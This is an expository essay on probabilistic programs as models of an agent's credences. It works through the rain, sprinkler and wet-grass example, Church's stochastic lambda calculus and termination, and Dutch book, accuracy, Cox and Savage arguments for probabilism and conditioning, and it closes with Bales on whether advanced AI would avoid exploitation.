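# Probabilistic programs as models of an agent's beliefs

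## What is a probabilistic program, and how does it state a belief?

A probabilistic program is a computer program that makes random choices, written in a language that also has an operation for taking evidence into account. Each run may give a different output. The program's text determines how often each output should occur, and so defines a probability distribution, which assigns a probability to each of a set of mutually exclusive possibilities, with the probabilities adding up to 1. In the lecture slides *Probabilistic Programming and Machine Learning*, Staton describes the field as writing statistical models by writing programs. Cognitive scientists and some theorists of artificial agents have used probabilistic programs more ambitiously, as a notation for what a reasoner believes.

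An agent is a system that takes in observations, holds beliefs and chooses actions in the light of goals. Its beliefs usually come in degrees. A credence is a degree of belief as a number between 0 and 1, so that an agent with credence 0.2 in rain thinks rain unlikely but would not be astonished by it. A distribution collects credences over a whole range of possibilities and keeps them consistent with one another. (Why anyone's degrees of belief should behave like probabilities is a separate question, with its own arguments.)

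Agent foundations is the mathematical study of what ideal and realistic agents are and how they should reason and choose. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) sets out an agenda for part of this field, including how an agent can learn about a world it is part of, how it should reason when its powers of deduction are limited, and how it can reason about agents more intelligent than it is. Studying any of these questions requires some way to represent beliefs, and probabilistic programs are a candidate precise enough to examine in detail.

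### Rain, a sprinkler and wet grass

Suppose an agent thinks that it rained last night with probability 0.2, that the garden sprinkler ran with probability 0.1 regardless of the weather, and that either would have left the grass wet. As a program:

```
rain      = flip(0.2)
sprinkler = flip(0.1)
wet       = rain or sprinkler
return rain
```

The function `flip(p)` tosses a weighted coin that comes up true with probability p. A trace is the record of every random choice in one run. This program makes two tosses, so it has four possible traces. The tosses are independent, so the probability of a trace is the product of the probabilities of its choices.

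| Rain | Sprinkler | Grass | Probability of the trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | wet | 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 |
| yes | no | wet | 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 |
| no | yes | wet | 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 |
| no | no | dry | 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 |

This table is the agent's prior, the distribution before the evidence comes in. The agent then sees wet grass. Conditioning on that observation means removing the traces that are inconsistent with it and rescaling the rest so that their probabilities again add up to 1. Removing the dry trace leaves three with a total probability of 0.28. The two with rain account for 0.20 of that, so the credence in rain rises from 0.2 to 0.2/0.28, or about 0.71. The rescaled table is the posterior, the distribution after the evidence.

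Bayes' rule expresses the same step as a formula. For a hypothesis H and evidence E with non-zero probability,

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E),

where P(H | E) is the probability of H given E. Rain guarantees wet grass, so P(E | H) is 1, and the rule gives 1 × 0.2 / 0.28 as before.

Next the agent learns that the sprinkler ran. Only two traces remain, with probabilities 0.02 and 0.08, so the credence in rain drops to 0.02/0.10 = 0.2, its prior value. Statisticians call this explaining away. Wet grass was evidence for rain only because something must have made it wet. The sprinkler would have done so whether or not it rained, so the wet grass is no longer evidence for rain. Rain and the sprinkler were independent in the prior, but once the agent has seen the wet grass, learning about one changes its credence in the other.

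The credence in rain returns to exactly 0.2 only if the sprinkler always wets the grass. If each cause works only nine times in ten, the credence after both observations is about 0.216, because wet grass is slightly more likely with both rain and the sprinkler than with the sprinkler alone. Freer, Roy and Tenenbaum (2012), in *Towards common-sense reasoning via conditional simulation*, found the same pattern in a larger example, a medical program with invented numbers. The prior probability of influenza is 0.08. In a patient with a fever and a sore neck who has meningitis and no other disease except possibly influenza, the probability of influenza is 0.09, close to the prior because meningitis already accounts for the symptoms. This result follows from the program's description of how diseases cause symptoms, without a separate rule.

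### What a language for such programs contains

Random primitives such as `flip` are the only source of chance. Everything else in the garden program, including `or`, is ordinary code. A modeller can therefore build a complicated distribution the way programmers build any complicated function, from smaller named functions that other programs can reuse.

Recursion, where a function calls itself, allows models of unlimited size. The number of dry days before the next rain is

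```
dry_days() = if flip(0.2) then 0 else 1 + dry_days()
```

which returns n with probability 0.8ⁿ × 0.2. Every whole number is possible, although the definition takes one line.

A probabilistic program may also need to remember its random choices. *Probabilistic programs as a unifying language of thought*, by Goodman, Gerstenberg and Tenenbaum, explains this with an example about eye colour in the language Church. A function that takes a person and returns blue or brown at random captures uncertainty about eye colour, but if it is called twice for Bob, it may return blue, then brown. Church's `mem` operator prevents this by memoising the function, so that it makes a random choice the first time it receives a given argument and returns the stored answer after that. Bob's eye colour is then unknown but stable, as uncertainty about a fact requires. *A Lambda-Calculus Foundation for Universal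 Probabilistic Programming* (2015) mentions that memoised functions of whole numbers can also serve as infinite lists of random values, of which a run creates only the entries it uses.

A second version of the example combines memory and recursion. With probability 0.1, a person's eye colour is random; otherwise it is copied from the father or the mother with equal probability, and the same function generates the parents' eye colours. The model is wrong about genetics, as its authors admit, but it defines credences about every ancestor of every person, while any one run generates eye colours for only a few of them. It also supports inference both from parents to children and from children to parents. If Bob's eyes are blue, the credence that his mother's are blue rises from 0.5 to 0.725, provided that his parents have no ancestors in common.

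The last ingredient is the query operator, which conditions a program and returns the posterior. It is defined as a loop that runs the program repeatedly, discarding each run that fails the condition, and returns the answer from the first run that satisfies it. In the garden example, about 28 runs in every 100 end with wet grass and about 20 of those have rain, so the loop returns rain with probability 20/28, as Bayes' rule requires. In an example from Freer and colleagues, the program draws a whole number from 1 to 180 and the condition is divisibility by 2, 3 and 5. The query returns 30, 60, 90, 120, 150 or 180 with equal probability, after about thirty attempts on average. A condition with probability zero would keep the loop running forever, so the definition excludes it. Many languages also let the programmer weight a run by how well it fits a measurement, whereas Church's loop only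 accepts or rejects it.

Conditioning needs no new primitive in a language that has coin tosses and recursion, because the loop is itself a recursive random program.

### How much such programs can express

The mathematical core of Church is the stochastic lambda calculus. The logician Alonzo Church devised the ordinary lambda calculus, a minimal programming language in which everything is a function. It can compute anything a computer can. Its expressions are variables, functions written λ(x) M, and applications (M N) of a function M to an argument N. The stochastic version adds the form M ⊕ N, which chooses between M and N by a fair coin toss. Running an expression means simplifying it step by step, substituting arguments into functions and tossing a coin at each ⊕, until it can't be simplified further.

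The order of the steps now matters. Suppose a function tests whether its argument equals itself, and we apply it to 0 ⊕ 1. If the random choice is made before the argument is passed to the function, the result is always true. If the choice is passed in unresolved, it is made twice, independently, and the result is false half the time. Goodman and colleagues evaluate the argument first.

With the order settled, the probability that expression M produces output N is a sum over finite runs:

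μ_M(N) = Σ 2^(−C(r)), over all finite runs r that lead from M to N,

where C(r) is the number of coin tosses in run r. The expression blue ⊕ (blue ⊕ brown), for example, reaches blue after one toss or after two, so the probability of blue is 1/2 + 1/4, or 3/4. If the sums for all possible outputs add up to 1, the expression represents a distribution.

The main theorem is that some expression of the stochastic lambda calculus represents every computable distribution. A distribution is computable if a single algorithm can calculate the probability of any output to any precision. Goodman, Gerstenberg and Tenenbaum state the general theorem without proof, but they prove the case of a single weighted coin. Suppose the language offers only fair coins and the model needs rain with probability 0.2. In binary, 0.2 is 0.00110011..., with 0011 repeating. The program tosses a fair coin for each binary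 place, reads heads as 1 and tails as 0, and stops at the first place where the coin and the digit differ. It answers "rain" if the coin is 0 and the digit is 1. The chance of stopping at place n is 1/2^n, and the 1s are at places 3, 4, 7, 8 and so on, so the probability of rain is 1/8 + 1/16 + 1/128 + 1/256 + ..., which is 0.2. The program needs two tosses on average.

Freer and colleagues extend the argument to distributions over any list of outputs. The program goes down the list and, at each item, tosses a coin with the right weight to decide whether to stop there. Conversely, they argue that anyone who has the program can go through all finite sequences of tosses, note which output each produces, and so compute increasingly tight lower and upper bounds on every output's probability. Programs that halt with probability one therefore define exactly the computable distributions.

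This result lets programs state a wide range of beliefs, but it has two limits. Some distributions are not computable, so no program can state them. Even when a program can state a distribution, its probabilities may be slow to compute. Freer and colleagues note that, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, a program can sample quickly from some distributions even though no fast method computes their probabilities.

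### Programs that may never halt

The coin procedure for 0.2 never stops if the tosses match the binary digits of 0.2 forever. This does no harm, because it has probability zero. Requiring a program to halt on every sequence of tosses would be very restrictive, since such a program can only produce probabilities that are whole multiples of some power of one half, such as 3/8 or 5/16, and 0.2 is not one of them. It is more sensible to require that a program halt with probability one. In *Church*, Goodman, Mansinghka and colleagues (2012) call an expression admissible when it meets this requirement, and they leave a query undefined when it does not.

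The requirement can fail through a small change to a number. Consider a process that splits in two with probability p and otherwise ends, where each half then behaves in the same way:

```
spread() = if flip(p) then { spread(); spread() } else stop
```

The program halts with some probability h. It either stops at once, with probability 1 − p, or splits, with probability p, in which case both halves must halt, so h = (1 − p) + p × h². The halting probability is the smaller solution of this equation, which is 1 when p ≤ 0.5 and (1 − p)/p when p > 0.5. For example, h is about 0.96 at p = 0.51 and two thirds at p = 0.6.

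If a program has a positive probability of never halting, the probabilities of its outputs add up to less than 1, so it defines a semi-measure rather than a distribution. Icard (2017) proves in *Beyond Almost-Sure Termination* that probabilistic programs, including those that might not halt, define exactly the enumerable semi-measures, whose values an algorithm can approach from below. He argues that models of cognition should allow programs that might not halt, partly because the line between halting and not halting is so hard to draw.

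Conditioning fails if even one run never halts, because the query loop never reaches its next attempt. Dividing every probability by the total probability of halting would make them sum to 1 again in theory, but in general an algorithm can only approximate that total from below, without knowing how close it is. *Analyzing Expected Outcomes and Almost-Sure Termination of Probabilistic Programs is Hard* (2014) proves that deciding whether a probabilistic program halts with probability 1 is strictly harder than the halting problem for ordinary programs, which no algorithm can solve. An agent that entertains arbitrary programs as hypotheses therefore has no general way to check that each one states a coherent set of credences.

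### Bayesian networks and the choice of language

The older notation for structured beliefs is the Bayesian network, which Judea Pearl introduced to AI in the 1980s. It is a diagram with a node for each variable and arrows that never form a loop, together with a table at each node giving the probabilities of its values for every combination of values at its parents, the nodes with arrows into it. The garden needs three nodes, with arrows from rain and sprinkler to wet grass. The probability of a complete state of affairs is the product of the relevant table entries:

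P(X₁, ..., Xₖ) = Π P(Xᵢ | parents of Xᵢ).

A probabilistic program can need far fewer numbers than an arbitrary distribution over the same variables. The medical program of Freer and colleagues has 11 diseases and 7 symptoms, each present or absent. Specifying an arbitrary distribution over these 18 variables takes 262,143 numbers, while their program takes 95.

Much of that saving comes from independence, which a network shows more plainly than a program does. Goodman and colleagues acknowledge this in the paper on Church, which uses a version of the sprinkler example as its first demonstration. Their argument for the program concerns models that have to grow. Suppose the agent does not know that rain has probability 0.2 and has only a record of past days. In the program, that probability becomes another random choice, with every value between 0 and 1 equally likely at first, and the query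 conditions on the record. After n days of which k were rainy, the credence in rain on the next day is (k + 1)/(n + 2), so two rainy days in ten give 0.25. Learning the model's parameters and drawing conclusions from it are now the same operation. Goodman and colleagues then extend the model so that days fall into an unknown number of types, each with its own chance of rain.

The main difference between a probabilistic program and a Bayesian network is that the network has a fixed set of nodes, while in a program the outcome of one random choice can determine which other choices exist. The eye-colour function follows one line of ancestors in one run and a longer line in another, so no finite diagram drawn beforehand contains every variable it might need. The difference is smaller for programs that always finish quickly. Freer and colleagues point out that such a program can be turned into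 a network by adding a node for every intermediate step of the computation, though many of these nodes would mean nothing to a human reader.

Some probabilistic programming languages restrict what a program can express to make inference easier, and others do not. *An Introduction to Probabilistic Programming* (van de Meent, Paige and colleagues, 2018) is organized around two languages. The first has no recursion and a finite number of variables, and its programs translate into graphs. The second has recursion and functions that take functions as arguments, so its programs can create variables as they run, but it needs inference methods that run the program repeatedly. Stan, which applied statisticians use widely, is a restricted language. A Stan program declares its unknown quantities in advance as a fixed list of continuous parameters. A discrete unknown, such as whether it rained, cannot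 be a parameter, so the modeller has to sum over the cases by hand. In return, Stan can use fast algorithms that rely on smoothness. Church and WebPPL, a successor to Church that runs in a web browser on top of JavaScript, are universal, meaning they can express any computable distribution, but the user has to find out whether inference is feasible.

Probabilistic programming has several origins. In 1956, Karel de Leeuw, Edward Moore, Claude Shannon and Norman Shapiro described a Turing machine with random input. Statisticians had BUGS, a language for Bayesian models that clearly influenced Stan. In computer science, PRISM grew out of logic programming, and Avi Pfeffer's IBAL (2001) grew out of functional programming. BLOG (2005) could describe worlds with an unknown number of objects. Church first appeared in 2008, and *Affine Monads and Lazy Structures for Bayesian Programming* (2022) places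 WebPPL, Anglican and Turing in the same tradition.

### The text, the distribution and the algorithm

People who say that an agent's belief "is" a probabilistic program may mean the program's text, the distribution it defines, or the algorithm that computes with it.

Different texts can define the same distribution. Here is a second program for the garden:

```
wet       = flip(0.28)
rain      = if wet then flip(0.2/0.28) else false
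sprinkler = if rain then flip(0.1) else wet
```

It gives every combination of rain, sprinkler and wet grass the same probability as the original, so an agent with this program would draw the same conclusions from any observation. But it reverses the causal order, generating the state of the grass first and then the weather from it. The order matters when the agent considers what would happen if someone hosed down the lawn. The agent can work that out from a program that follows the causal order, but not from the distribution alone.

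An agent can use different algorithms to compute the credence that a program defines. To find the credence in rain given wet grass, it could list the four traces and divide, or run the query loop and count. Listing gives 0.714, and a count over a thousand accepted runs will typically miss that figure by one or two percentage points. Freer and colleagues state that their loop is meant to define a distribution and that they do not expect anyone to run it in practice, where faster methods can compute or approximate the same answer. Van de Meent and colleagues also distinguish denoting an inference problem from solving it.

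An example from Staton shows the difference between the belief a program states and the computation used to draw a conclusion from it. A quick poll of 100 voters splits 51 to 49, and the question is how likely the leading side is to win. The program draws that side's true vote share uniformly between 0 and 1, draws 100 votes from it, and reports whether the share exceeds one half. Staton's crude method is to run the program millions of times, discard the runs that don't match the poll, and find the fraction of the remaining runs in which the share exceeds one half, which is 0.58. Someone who finds 0.58 implausible might object to the uniform prior, since real elections are rarely won with 95 per cent of the vote, and would then need to change the program's text. They might instead suspect that too few runs survived for a reliable estimate, which can be fixed by improving the computation without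 changing the text.

An agent's credences can go wrong in the same two ways, and the agent may also be unable to access them. The medical program's 95 numbers and few lines of code determine a response to each of the 387,420,489 situations in which a doctor knows some of the 18 facts and not others. An agent that stores the program has, in one sense, a credence for each situation, although it has computed almost none of these credences.

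## Why represent an agent's beliefs as probabilities?

Suppose a program returns "rain" with probability 0.4, returns "no rain" with probability 0.5, and never halts with probability 0.1. An agent that took its credences from this program would have credence 0.4 that it rained and 0.5 that it did not. One of the two must be true, yet the credences add up to only 0.9. Most people sense a mistake here, but explaining it takes an argument.

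Probabilism is the view that a rational agent's credences obey the axioms of probability. Under these axioms, each credence lies between 0 and 1, and a logical truth, such as "it rained or it did not rain", has credence 1. If A and B cannot both be true, the credence in "A or B" is the credence in A plus the credence in B. So the credences in "it rained" and "it did not rain" must add up to 1. Philosophers call credences that break the axioms incoherent.

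### Dutch books

A unit bet on a proposition pays 1 if the proposition is true and nothing if it is false. Suppose the agent treats its credence in a proposition as the fair price of a unit bet on it, and would buy or sell at that price. If its credence is 0.4 in rain and 0.5 in no rain, a bookmaker can buy both bets from it for 0.90. The agent must then pay out 1 whatever the weather, so it loses 0.10. If both credences are 0.6, the agent would buy both bets for 1.20 and get only 1 back. Each pair of bets is a Dutch book, a set of bets that guarantees one side a loss.

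The Dutch book argument concludes that a rational agent's credences must obey the probability axioms. It assumes that an agent with credence q in a proposition should be willing to buy or sell, for $q, a bet that pays $1 if the proposition is true and nothing otherwise. The Dutch book theorem states that if an agent's prices break the axioms, someone can combine bets at those prices so that the agent is certain to lose money. The argument also assumes that it is irrational to be open to a guaranteed loss. Frank Ramsey mentioned these guaranteed-loss bets in passing in 1926, and Bruno de Finetti made them central to his account of probability in 1937.

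The theorem has a short proof. An agent whose price for a bet is above 1 will pay more than the bet can return, and one whose price is below 0 will pay somebody to take the bet from it. An agent that prices a logical truth below 1 will sell, for less than 1, a bet that is sure to cost it 1. For the addition rule, the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* uses an agent with credences of 0.4 in A, 0.2 in B and 0.5 in "A or B", where A and B can't both be true. The agent buys separate bets on A and B for a total of 0.60 and sells a bet on "A or B" for 0.50. The two bets it bought return exactly what it owes on the one it sold, so it loses 0.10 whatever happens.

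Guaranteed losses are a reason to obey the axioms only if obeying them prevents such losses. John Kemeny and R. Sherman Lehman proved independently in 1955 that it does. Suppose an agent's credences obey the axioms and it accepts a bet only if the expected net payoff (the payoff minus the price) is zero or more. The expected net payoff of several bets together is the sum of their separate expected net payoffs, so it is also zero or more. Since this total is a weighted average of the net payoffs in each possible outcome, at least one outcome must leave the agent no worse off.

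This proof covers only finitely many bets. The function `dry_days()` in the previous section spreads credence over every whole number, and extending the addition rule to infinite lists requires a further axiom, countable additivity. The Dutch book for this axiom needs infinitely many bets, which nobody could settle. De Finetti and Savage declined to make the axiom a requirement of rationality. It forbids equal credence in every whole number, which troubles people. Anyone who states beliefs as programs has already accepted this restriction, since no program that halts with probability one can return every whole number with equal probability.

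### Is a betting loss a fault of belief?

The guaranteed loss need never happen, because an agent can refuse to bet or, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* points out, may never meet a bookmaker clever enough to exploit it. A more serious problem for the argument is that the agent with credences 0.4 and 0.5 would also buy both bets for 0.90 and collect 1, a guaranteed profit. Alan Hájek calls this a Czech book, and parallel reasoning would imply that agents ought to break the axioms. His repair is to let agents accept favourable bets as well as exactly fair ones. An agent with credences 0.4 and 0.6 would then buy the two bets for 0.35 and 0.55, so coherent agents can also make guaranteed profits, but only incoherent agents are open to guaranteed losses.

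Credence is also less closely tied to betting price than the argument requires. Someone who has 4 dollars and needs 2 for the bus might accept either of two 2-dollar bets but sensibly refuse to take both. Someone who is nearly certain that he will buy no bets today would still be foolish to pay 0.95 for a bet on it, because buying the bet would make it false. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, which gives this last example, concludes that credences cannot simply be betting prices.

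Many defenders therefore treat the bets as revealing an inconsistency that exists whether or not anyone bets. Ramsey had already remarked that an agent who broke the laws of probability would choose differently depending on how someone presented the options. In the rain example, a bet on rain and a bet on no rain are together worth exactly 1. The agent values the pair at 0.90 when it prices the bets separately, but at 1 when it considers them together.

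One way to make the Dutch book argument independent of the agent's desire for money is to imagine a counterpart with the same beliefs who wants only wealth and values every extra unit of money equally. This counterpart would accept the losing bets. If the rationality of a belief does not depend on what the believer wants, then a fault in the counterpart's beliefs is also a fault in the agent's. David Christensen defended an argument of this kind in 2004. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that beliefs support bets only in combination with preferences, so the fault may lie in the combination. It concludes that a Dutch book does reveal a defect in how the agent evaluates options, given idealised assumptions about how credences guide evaluation. That is most of what is needed to defend probabilism for an agent that holds beliefs in order to choose actions, but it is a weaker result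 for anyone who wants a logic of belief independent of action.

### Accuracy

James Joyce proposed in 1998 to leave bets out altogether and ask how close credences come to the truth. If it rained, the ideal credences are 1 in rain and 0 in no rain, and if it did not they are the reverse. The Brier score, which Glenn Brier devised for weather forecasts, adds up the squared differences between an agent's credences and the ideal ones, so a lower score is better. The incoherent agent does badly by this measure:

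| Credences in rain and no rain | Score if it rained | Score if it did not |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 and 0.5 | 0.36 + 0.25 = 0.61 | 0.16 + 0.25 = 0.41 |
| 0.45 and 0.55 | 0.3025 + 0.3025 = 0.605 | 0.2025 + 0.2025 = 0.405 |

The coherent pair is more accurate in both cases. Each pair of credences is a point on a plane. The two ideal states are the points (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the coherent pairs lie on the straight line between them. Moving from (0.4, 0.5) to the nearest point on the line, (0.45, 0.55), brings the credences closer to both ideal states. By Pythagoras' theorem, each squared distance falls by 0.05² + 0.05² = 0.005, which is the improvement in each column.

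For any scoring rule that is continuous and strictly proper, each incoherent set of credences has a coherent alternative that scores better however the world turns out. No alternative to a coherent set scores at least as well in every case and better in some. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011) traces this general result from de Finetti and Savage to proofs published in 2022. Probabilism follows if we also assume that strictly proper rules measure what is good about credences, and that it is irrational to hold credences when an alternative is certain to do better and is not itself beaten in a similar way.

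A scoring rule is strictly proper if every coherent agent expects its own credences to score better than any others. Suppose an agent has credence 0.7 in rain and is considering credence x instead. If the penalty is the squared distance from the truth, its expected penalty is 0.7(1 − x)² + 0.3x², which is smallest at x = 0.7. If the penalty is the distance itself, the expected penalty is 0.7(1 − x) + 0.3x, and the agent expects to do best by raising its credence to 1.

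Whether the argument works depends on the scoring rule. Under plain distance, credences x in rain and y in no rain score (1 − x) + y if it rained and x + (1 − y) if it did not. These scores always add up to 2, so no change can improve both, and the argument gives no reason to reject the incoherent pair (0.4, 0.5). Joyce later argued for strict propriety on the grounds that every coherent set of credences is the uniquely rational response to some possible evidence, so a good measure should never make someone with those credences expect an alternative to do as well. Hájek criticised this argument, and Richard Pettigrew defended it. It seems to favour coherent credences over incoherent ones from the start, which someone not already drawn to probabilism might not accept.

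Graham Oddie objects that closeness to the truth should sometimes count for more than these rules allow. The flag of Suriname has one star. Someone certain that it has two is arguably nearer the truth than someone who divides their credence equally between two and three, but the Brier penalty is 2 for the first person and only 1.5 for the second. Kenny Easwaran and Branden Fitelson worry that improving accuracy can conflict with the evidence. Suppose the agent with credences 0.4 in rain and 0.5 in no rain knows that the objective chance of rain was 0.4. Every pair of credences that scores better whether or not it rained changes the 0.4, and so conflicts with what the agent knows. The agent could move to 0.4 and 0.6, which fits its evidence, but that pair has a higher penalty if it rained (0.72 against 0.61). Pettigrew and Joyce have replied that accuracy and evidence do not really compete,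 and Meacham examines whether their replies succeed.

### Cox's theorem

In 1946, the physicist Richard Cox started instead from conditions on any numerical measure of plausibility. He assumed that the plausibility of A given some information C is a real number, and that the plausibility of "not A" given C depends only on that number. He also assumed that the plausibility of "A and B" given C is a function F of the plausibility of B given C and the plausibility of A given both B and C. He took F to be smooth and increasing in both arguments.

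The work is done by the fact that "A and B and C" means the same however one groups its parts. Working out its plausibility in two ways gives the equation

F(x, F(y, z)) = F(F(x, y), z).

If the equation holds for all x, y and z in a range, then some rescaling of the plausibilities turns F into multiplication. The condition on "not A" then fixes the rescaling so that the rescaled plausibilities of a proposition and its negation add up to 1. The original plausibilities are therefore probabilities written on another scale, much as a temperature can be written in Fahrenheit instead of Celsius.

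Each assumption rules out some agents. For example, an agent that represents its uncertainty by a set of probability distributions, called a credal set, does not represent plausibility as a single number. The gap that Joseph Halpern found in 1999 is more surprising because it arises even if we accept all of Cox's assumptions. An agent that considers finitely many possibilities has finitely many plausibility values, so the equation constrains F only at the combinations of x, y and z that actually occur. Halpern constructed an example with twelve possible worlds in which smooth functions satisfy Cox's conditions, but no rescaling turns the plausibilities into probabilities.

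Cox's theorem is usually repaired by requiring that the plausibility values come arbitrarily close to every combination of numbers, which takes infinitely many propositions. The garden has only four possible traces, so the repaired theorem covers it only if the agent also has opinions about infinitely many unrelated propositions, such as the results of imaginary coin tosses. Perhaps an agent should be able to consider a coin toss alongside any question, but then the conclusion about rain depends on how the agent would reason about coins, which Cox's original conditions don't cover.

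### From preferences to probabilities

Leonard Savage's *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954) derives credences from preferences between acts, where an act assigns an outcome to each possible state of the world. His axioms require the agent to rank all acts in a consistent order. They include the sure-thing principle: if two acts have the same outcomes whenever an event E does not occur, the agent's preference between them depends only on their outcomes when E occurs. The axioms also require that the agent's choice of which event to stake a prize on does not depend on the prize, and that the agent can divide the possible states into events as improbable as it likes.

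An agent that would rather win a prize if it rains than if it snows thereby counts rain as more likely than snow. To turn such comparisons into numbers, the agent compares rain with events built from many pieces that it regards as equally likely. If it prefers staking the prize on rain to staking it on 39 pieces out of 100, and prefers 41 pieces to rain, its credence in rain lies between 0.39 and 0.41. Finer divisions narrow the gap to a single number. Savage proved that an agent satisfying all his axioms acts as if it maximised expected utility,

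EU(a) = Σ Cr(s) × U(a, s), summed over all states s,

where Cr(s) is the agent's credence in state s and U(a, s) is the utility of the outcome that act a has in that state. Only one probability function fits the preferences, and the utilities are fixed apart from the choice of a zero and a unit.

The axioms are open to dispute. In Maurice Allais's example, many people prefer a certain million to a lottery with an 89 per cent chance of a million, a 10 per cent chance of five million and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. The same people often prefer a 10 per cent chance of five million to an 11 per cent chance of one million. If each option is treated as a draw from the same hundred tickets, 89 tickets pay the same whichever option a person takes, a million in the first choice and nothing in the second. The other eleven offer the same options in both choices, either a million on every ticket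 or five million on ten and nothing on one. The two preferences together therefore violate the sure-thing principle, but the people who have them are not obviously irrational.

Christensen (2001), in *Preference-Based Arguments for Probabilism*, challenges the step from Savage's theorem to probabilism rather than the theorem's axioms. The theorem shows that an agent's preferences can be represented by certain coherent credences, but probabilism also requires that the agent actually have those credences. Patrick Maher defends this claim by treating credences as a device for interpreting preferences, so that whichever credences make perfect sense of the preferences are the right ones. Christensen replies that credences explain more than preferences. A film character grows more afraid as he becomes more confident that a stranger is in the house, an athlete does badly because she doubts she will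 succeed, and patients improve because they believe their medicine works. Credences that fit an agent's preferences perfectly might fit these other facts poorly, so the agent's real credences could be incoherent even if its preferences satisfied the axioms.

Hájek makes the related objection that acting as if one had certain credences is not the same as having them. In Lyle Zynda's example, each probability p is replaced with 9p + 1, so that beliefs run from 1 to 10, and the rule for choosing acts is adjusted to compensate. The new agent makes the same choices as the old one, but its degrees of belief are not additive. Two exclusive events with probabilities 0.4 and 0.5 receive 4.6 and 5.5, which sum to 10.1, while their disjunction receives 9.1. The example shows that choices alone do not settle whether the agent's internal states are probabilities, although one can fairly call the difference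 a change of scale.

Christensen's own remedy is to treat the link between belief and preference as a requirement on ideally rational agents only. If an ideal agent's preferences should make sense given its beliefs, disordered preferences can reveal disordered beliefs, even if belief is not defined in terms of preference.

### Why update by conditioning?

The arguments so far only constrain credences at one moment, so an agent could be coherent before and after looking at the lawn and still respond absurdly to what it saw. The query operator sets the agent's credence in rain after seeing wet grass equal to its earlier conditional credence in rain given wet grass. David Lewis devised a Dutch book argument for updating this way, and Paul Teller first published the argument in 1973.

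In the garden example, the agent's prior credence is 0.2 in rain and 0.28 in wet grass, so its credence in rain given wet grass is about 0.714. Suppose the agent plans to raise its credence in rain to only 0.5 if it finds the grass wet. A bookmaker who knows this plan sells the agent the first three bets below before it checks the grass. If the grass is wet, he then buys the fourth bet from the agent at the agent's new price.

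| Transaction | Dry grass | Wet, with rain | Wet, no rain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent pays 0.200 for a bet returning 1 if it rained and the grass is wet | −0.200 | +0.800 | −0.200 |
| Agent pays 0.514 for a bet returning 0.714 if the grass is dry | +0.200 | −0.514 | −0.514 |
| Agent pays 0.060 for a bet returning 0.214 if the grass is wet | −0.060 | +0.154 | +0.154 |
| Agent sells, for 0.500, a bet returning 1 if it rained | no sale | −0.500 | +0.500 |
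| Total | −0.060 | −0.060 | −0.060 |

Each transaction is fair by the agent's credences at the time, yet the agent loses 0.06 in every case. If the agent had planned to move to a credence above 0.714, the bookmaker would have reversed the bets. Brian Skyrms proved the converse, that an agent who follows the conditioning rule is safe from such a strategy.

Bas van Fraassen pointed out that the argument counts only against an agent that plans in advance to follow a rival rule. The bookmaker has to choose his bets before anyone sees the grass, so if the agent has no fixed policy and simply finds itself at 0.5 afterwards, he had no way of knowing which bets to sell. The argument does apply to an agent whose program specifies how it will update. Gallow (2019), in *Diachronic Dutch Books and Evidential Import*, identifies a further assumption, that the pieces of evidence the agent might receive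 exclude one another. This holds for "the grass is wet" and "the grass is dry", but not for "the grass is wet" and "the path is wet" if the agent might learn either one alone.

Others doubt that losing money over time shows anything wrong with an agent. A bookmaker can use a similar strategy against agents who violate the principle of Reflection, which says that an agent's current credence in A, supposing that its future credence in A will be r, should be r. Christensen imagines someone who has taken a drug that will soon convince him he can fly. He should not defer to his future opinion, but if he doesn't, a bookmaker can exploit him. Christensen compares a person at two times to two people who disagree, whom a bookmaker could also exploit without either being irrational. Miller (2022), in *Nonrational Belief Paradoxes as Byzantine Failures*, rejects the contrast with ordinary Dutch books,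 arguing that all these losses arise from the same kind of uncorrected error.

An argument from accuracy avoids the dispute about bookmakers. Suppose an agent's prior gives rain a probability of 0.714 conditional on wet grass. By that prior, if the grass is wet, a credence of 0.714 in rain has an expected squared error of about 0.204, compared with 0.25 for a credence of 0.5. The agent therefore has reason, by its own prior, to plan to condition on what it sees. This argument, too, is about plans, and it gives no reason to trust the prior itself.

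### Would advanced AI systems avoid exploitation?

Steve Omohundro in 2008 and Eliezer Yudkowsky later used arguments of this kind to suggest that a sufficiently capable artificial agent would avoid choices that lead to guaranteed losses, and would therefore act as if it maximised expected utility. A Dutch book exploits an agent's credences, but these arguments usually rely on a money pump, which exploits its preferences through a series of trades that leaves it worse off by its own standards. An agent that prefers bananas to apples, carrots to bananas and apples to carrots will pay a penny for each trade and end up with the apple it started with, three pennies poorer.

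Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, reconstructs the argument and rejects each of its premises. He takes the agent's credences for granted and asks whether its preferences over gambles satisfy four axioms: completeness (any two gambles are comparable), transitivity, continuity and independence. The first premise is that an agent who violates any of these axioms is exploitable. Bales finds no argument that shows this for continuity. An agent might violate continuity by paying a penny to avoid any chance of some terrible outcome, however small the chance, but it gets something for the penny and faces no guaranteed loss. Elliott Thornley also disputes the case for completeness. An agent with no preference either way between A and B might trade A for B and then B for a slightly worse version of A, but it can avoid this by refusing any option worse than one it has already turned down.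 Bales suspects that the exploitation argument for completeness works when the aim is only to model behaviour.

He also disputes the premise that advanced systems will be unexploitable. Companies compete fiercely, yet their boards decide by majority vote, which can produce cyclic preferences even when each member's preferences are consistent. An exploitable preference does harm only if somebody has the knowledge, means and motive to exploit it, and a fraudster can usually find easier methods, such as lying. Removing every exploitable preference takes effort that could have improved the system elsewhere, and exact expected utility maximisation is computationally intractable when the agent describes the world in fine detail.

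Even with a successful argument, we could predict little about an agent's behaviour without knowing something about its utilities. The agent that paid three pennies to get its apple back counts as maximising expected utility if it values a banana at noon, a carrot at one o'clock and an apple at two. Bales shows in this way that any behaviour fits some utility function, so a useful prediction requires a separate account of what AI systems are likely to want.

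Bales still thinks that pressure to perform well will push systems towards approximating expected utility maximisation, especially in situations they meet often and where exploitation is a serious risk. This is plausible as a claim about tendencies, but it gives no reason to expect a capable system to be exactly coherent. Because Bales is concerned with what such systems do, it also leaves open whether they contain anything resembling a probability distribution.

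### Coherent beliefs can still be wrong

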